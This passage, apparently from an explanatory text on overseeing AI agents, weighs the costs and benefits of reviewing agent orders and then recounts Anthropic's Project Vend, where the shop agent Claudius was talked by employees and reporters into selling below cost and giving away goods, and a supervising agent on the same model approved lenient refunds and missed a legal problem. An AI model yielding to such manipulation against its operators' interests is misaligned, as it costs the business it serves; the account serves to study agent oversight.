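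The value of *p* is harder to find because many faults go undetected. The company could estimate it by auditing orders at random. If it found 6 faulty orders among 300, its estimate would be 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.3 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the review would be worthwhile throughout that range, since it breaks even at about 0.5 percent.

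The loss is probably the hardest to estimate. A few very bad orders may account for most of it, and a small sample may contain none of them. An error can also repeat, as when the manufacturer's agent ordered forty times at an inflated price, so *L* has to include the loss from every order placed before someone notices. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action, or how far errors spread, for agents in real use.

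Both matter in their own model of delegation. If the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, the company should review every action. If the expected harm is smaller and errors don't spread, it should review none. Reviewing only some actions makes sense when the expected harm of each is small but errors spread, because an occasional review can stop a series of them.

The calculation is also a reason not to run similar checks in succession. Once a review has caught 90 percent of the faults, only about 0.2 percent of orders still contain one. A second review of equal quality would be worth about €5 but cost €13, even if its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. A check at another level may be better value because it can catch different faults. For example, comparing the delivered chairs with the order would reveal missing chairs, which no review of the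 order could.

Average costs aren't enough to decide every case. If one bad contract could bankrupt a company, the company may pay for a check that costs more than its average benefit. The approval rule also makes a particular manager answerable for large purchases, which the company may want even if the manager rarely finds a fault.

### Procedures and targets in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop the company set up with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. Claudius researched products, set prices and sold goods to Anthropic's staff. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

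For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item, and it could compare suppliers in a web browser. Anthropic also instructed it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic considers this procedure one of the most effective changes.

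Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items fell by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled, both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the supervisor was not much help and may have done harm.

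This resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, since pressure to limit discounts and loss-making sales left other ways to give money away. Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. Both were ready to commit to buying onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Neither a sales target nor a check of prices and delivery times would have caught the legal problem.

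Loss-making weeks became rare as the second phase went on, but the phase was not a controlled trial. Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and supervision in overlapping steps, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the results don't isolate the effect of the procedure. They also provide little evidence about unsupervised purchasing, because Anthropic withheld access to payments so that Claudius had to consult a person before buying stock.

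The improvements did not make the agent robust against determined customers. Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory.

A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more successful than the chief executive, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation between that agent's work and Claudius's. Andon Labs has since divided the work in its businesses in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reports that each business has a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. If the chair company did the same, one agent might receive the manager's message and another might place the orders, so the harness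 would need both agents' records to apply the approval rule.
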